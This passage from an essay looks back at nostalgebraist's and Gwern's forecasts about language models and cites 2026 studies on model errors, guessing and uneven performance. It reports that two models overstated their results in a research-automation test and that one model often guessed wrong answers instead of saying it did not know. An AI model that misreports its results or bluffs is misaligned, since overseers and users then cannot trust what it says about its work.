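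Some errors in 2026 look like the ones mathematicians make. OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts after one day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). In *TheoPhysEval* (2026), Chandra and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, and it got 49 right. The researchers had first marked several of its correct answers wrong because of mistakes in the human solutions. For problems of this kind, nostalgebraist's view that no one can rely on a model to know anything no longer holds.

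Guessing is harder to eliminate. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported that when GPT-6.2 Astra couldn't answer a factual question correctly, it gave a wrong answer 59% of the time instead of admitting that it didn't know. For Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the figure was 4%. Both are leading models, so the difference suggests that guessing depends heavily on how a developer trains a model, and that making a model larger won't automatically stop it from guessing. OpenAI researchers argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that ordinary tests encourage guessing because they never give points for "I don't know".

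Performance also remains uneven. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents, working alone, succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. People's performance is uneven too, and writing serving code may be harder. Epoch AI found a more surprising contrast in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), which tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their reports.

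One explanation for the uneven gains is that reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued this in a December 2024 essay that Willison (2024) excerpted. They expected longer thinking to help with code and mathematics but saw little reason for it to help much with writing or translation. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they and Rishi Bommasani described a "growing chasm" between performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. This unevenness is less mysterious than the kind nostalgebraist described, because people can partly predict it from how developers train the models. None of these studies measures the inconsistency that bothered nostalgebraist most, where a model solves a problem in one wording and fails it in another for no visible reason.

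### What nostalgebraist kept and withdrew

In December 2021, a month after publishing the essay, nostalgebraist reviewed the original post on the GPT-3 paper and decided that it "holds up well in hindsight". Nostalgebraist withdrew the complaint about the name and the harshest remark about the paper, but kept the main criticisms.

A reader objected that the post seemed to be about a paper and the essay about a model. Nostalgebraist answered that both rested on the same claim, that the few-shot results were "philosophically confusing and numerically unimpressive". The post concluded from it that the paper was disappointing, and the essay concluded that nobody yet understood what GPT-3 could do.

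Nostalgebraist also corrected the essay before publishing it. The draft had said that it was very hard to find a point where scale "flips a switch". In a note added in November 2021, nostalgebraist admitted writing this without knowing about BIG-bench, whose organisers had already shown early results. Performance improved smoothly on two of their four example tasks and suddenly, at around 100 billion parameters, on the other two. Average performance across all the tasks also began to rise faster at about that size, though nostalgebraist warned that this depended on which tasks were included.

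At the end of 2022, soon after ChatGPT appeared, nostalgebraist predicted in the Tumblr post *gpt-4 prediction* that GPT-4 "won't be very useful". Nostalgebraist declined to guess what GPT-4 would be able to do, because research since GPT-3 had found almost no reliable pattern in when abilities appear. GPT-3, for example, had become a skilled translator before it could do fairly simple arithmetic, and it still couldn't read Morse code. Nostalgebraist thought anyone who guessed correctly would get credit for insight they didn't have.

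The forecast was that, for at least a year after GPT-4's commercial release, businesses would use it for the same kinds of work as GPT-3, in roughly the same amounts. Nostalgebraist argued that the main obstacle was that people didn't know how to use such models. OpenAI was selling something like a nuclear reactor with thousands of unlabelled knobs and leaving customers to work out what to connect it to. Training a model to talk like a helpful assistant only hid the problem, because the assistant would give a different made-up account of its abilities each time someone asked.

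Nostalgebraist proposed a test based on OpenAI's projection that its revenue would grow dramatically in 2023 and 2024. Either that projection or nostalgebraist's forecast would come true. Reuters reported in December 2022 that OpenAI projected revenue of $200 million for 2023 and $1 billion for 2024. Its revenue in 2024 was about $3.7 billion, so the forecast failed this test badly. Much of the revenue came from ordinary people paying for ChatGPT, whose assistant nostalgebraist had described as a facade that would attract new users and then confuse them. The forecast was more accurate about the kinds of work the models could do. Nostalgebraist had said it would be wrong if businesses could buy good, publishable novels or all the work of a typical junior programmer, and GPT-4 provided neither.

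### Gwern's notes on himself

In his May 2022 review, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern found that "the curves have not bent." He noted with some irritation that researchers who had thought GPT-3's gains too small to justify the cost had quickly come to consider them too obvious to be interesting. He also made forecasts for the next two years, and has since added bracketed notes on how some of them turned out.

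Gwern called one of his forecasts "the most important wrong prediction". He had expected the large technology companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their best models directly, but ChatGPT's success frightened them into doing so within months. He doesn't blame himself, because nobody at OpenAI had foreseen that success either. But he had made a similar mistake in 2020, when he thought GPT-3 was unlikely to start an arms race. Nostalgebraist, who disagreed with him about the models, also badly underestimated how people would respond to them.

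His technical forecasts did better. He expected video and music generation to arrive, and wrote that models would gain a lot from methods that let them reason in writing, which he repeated in his 2025 note. Under "wildcards", he asked whether automated theorem proving might be "near a phase transition", four years before the results of 2026. He also revised his view of size after Chinchilla, predicting that no one would build an ordinary model larger than PaLM and that developers would instead train models of that size more fully.

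Other forecasts remain unproven. Gwern had expected large vision models to become robust against images designed to fool them, but he notes that researchers abandoned the question. He had also expected models to keep learning while in use. He still thinks the research supports this, but concedes that nobody does it in practice. The page links to a third party's October 2024 evaluation of the forecasts, which readers can compare with his own.
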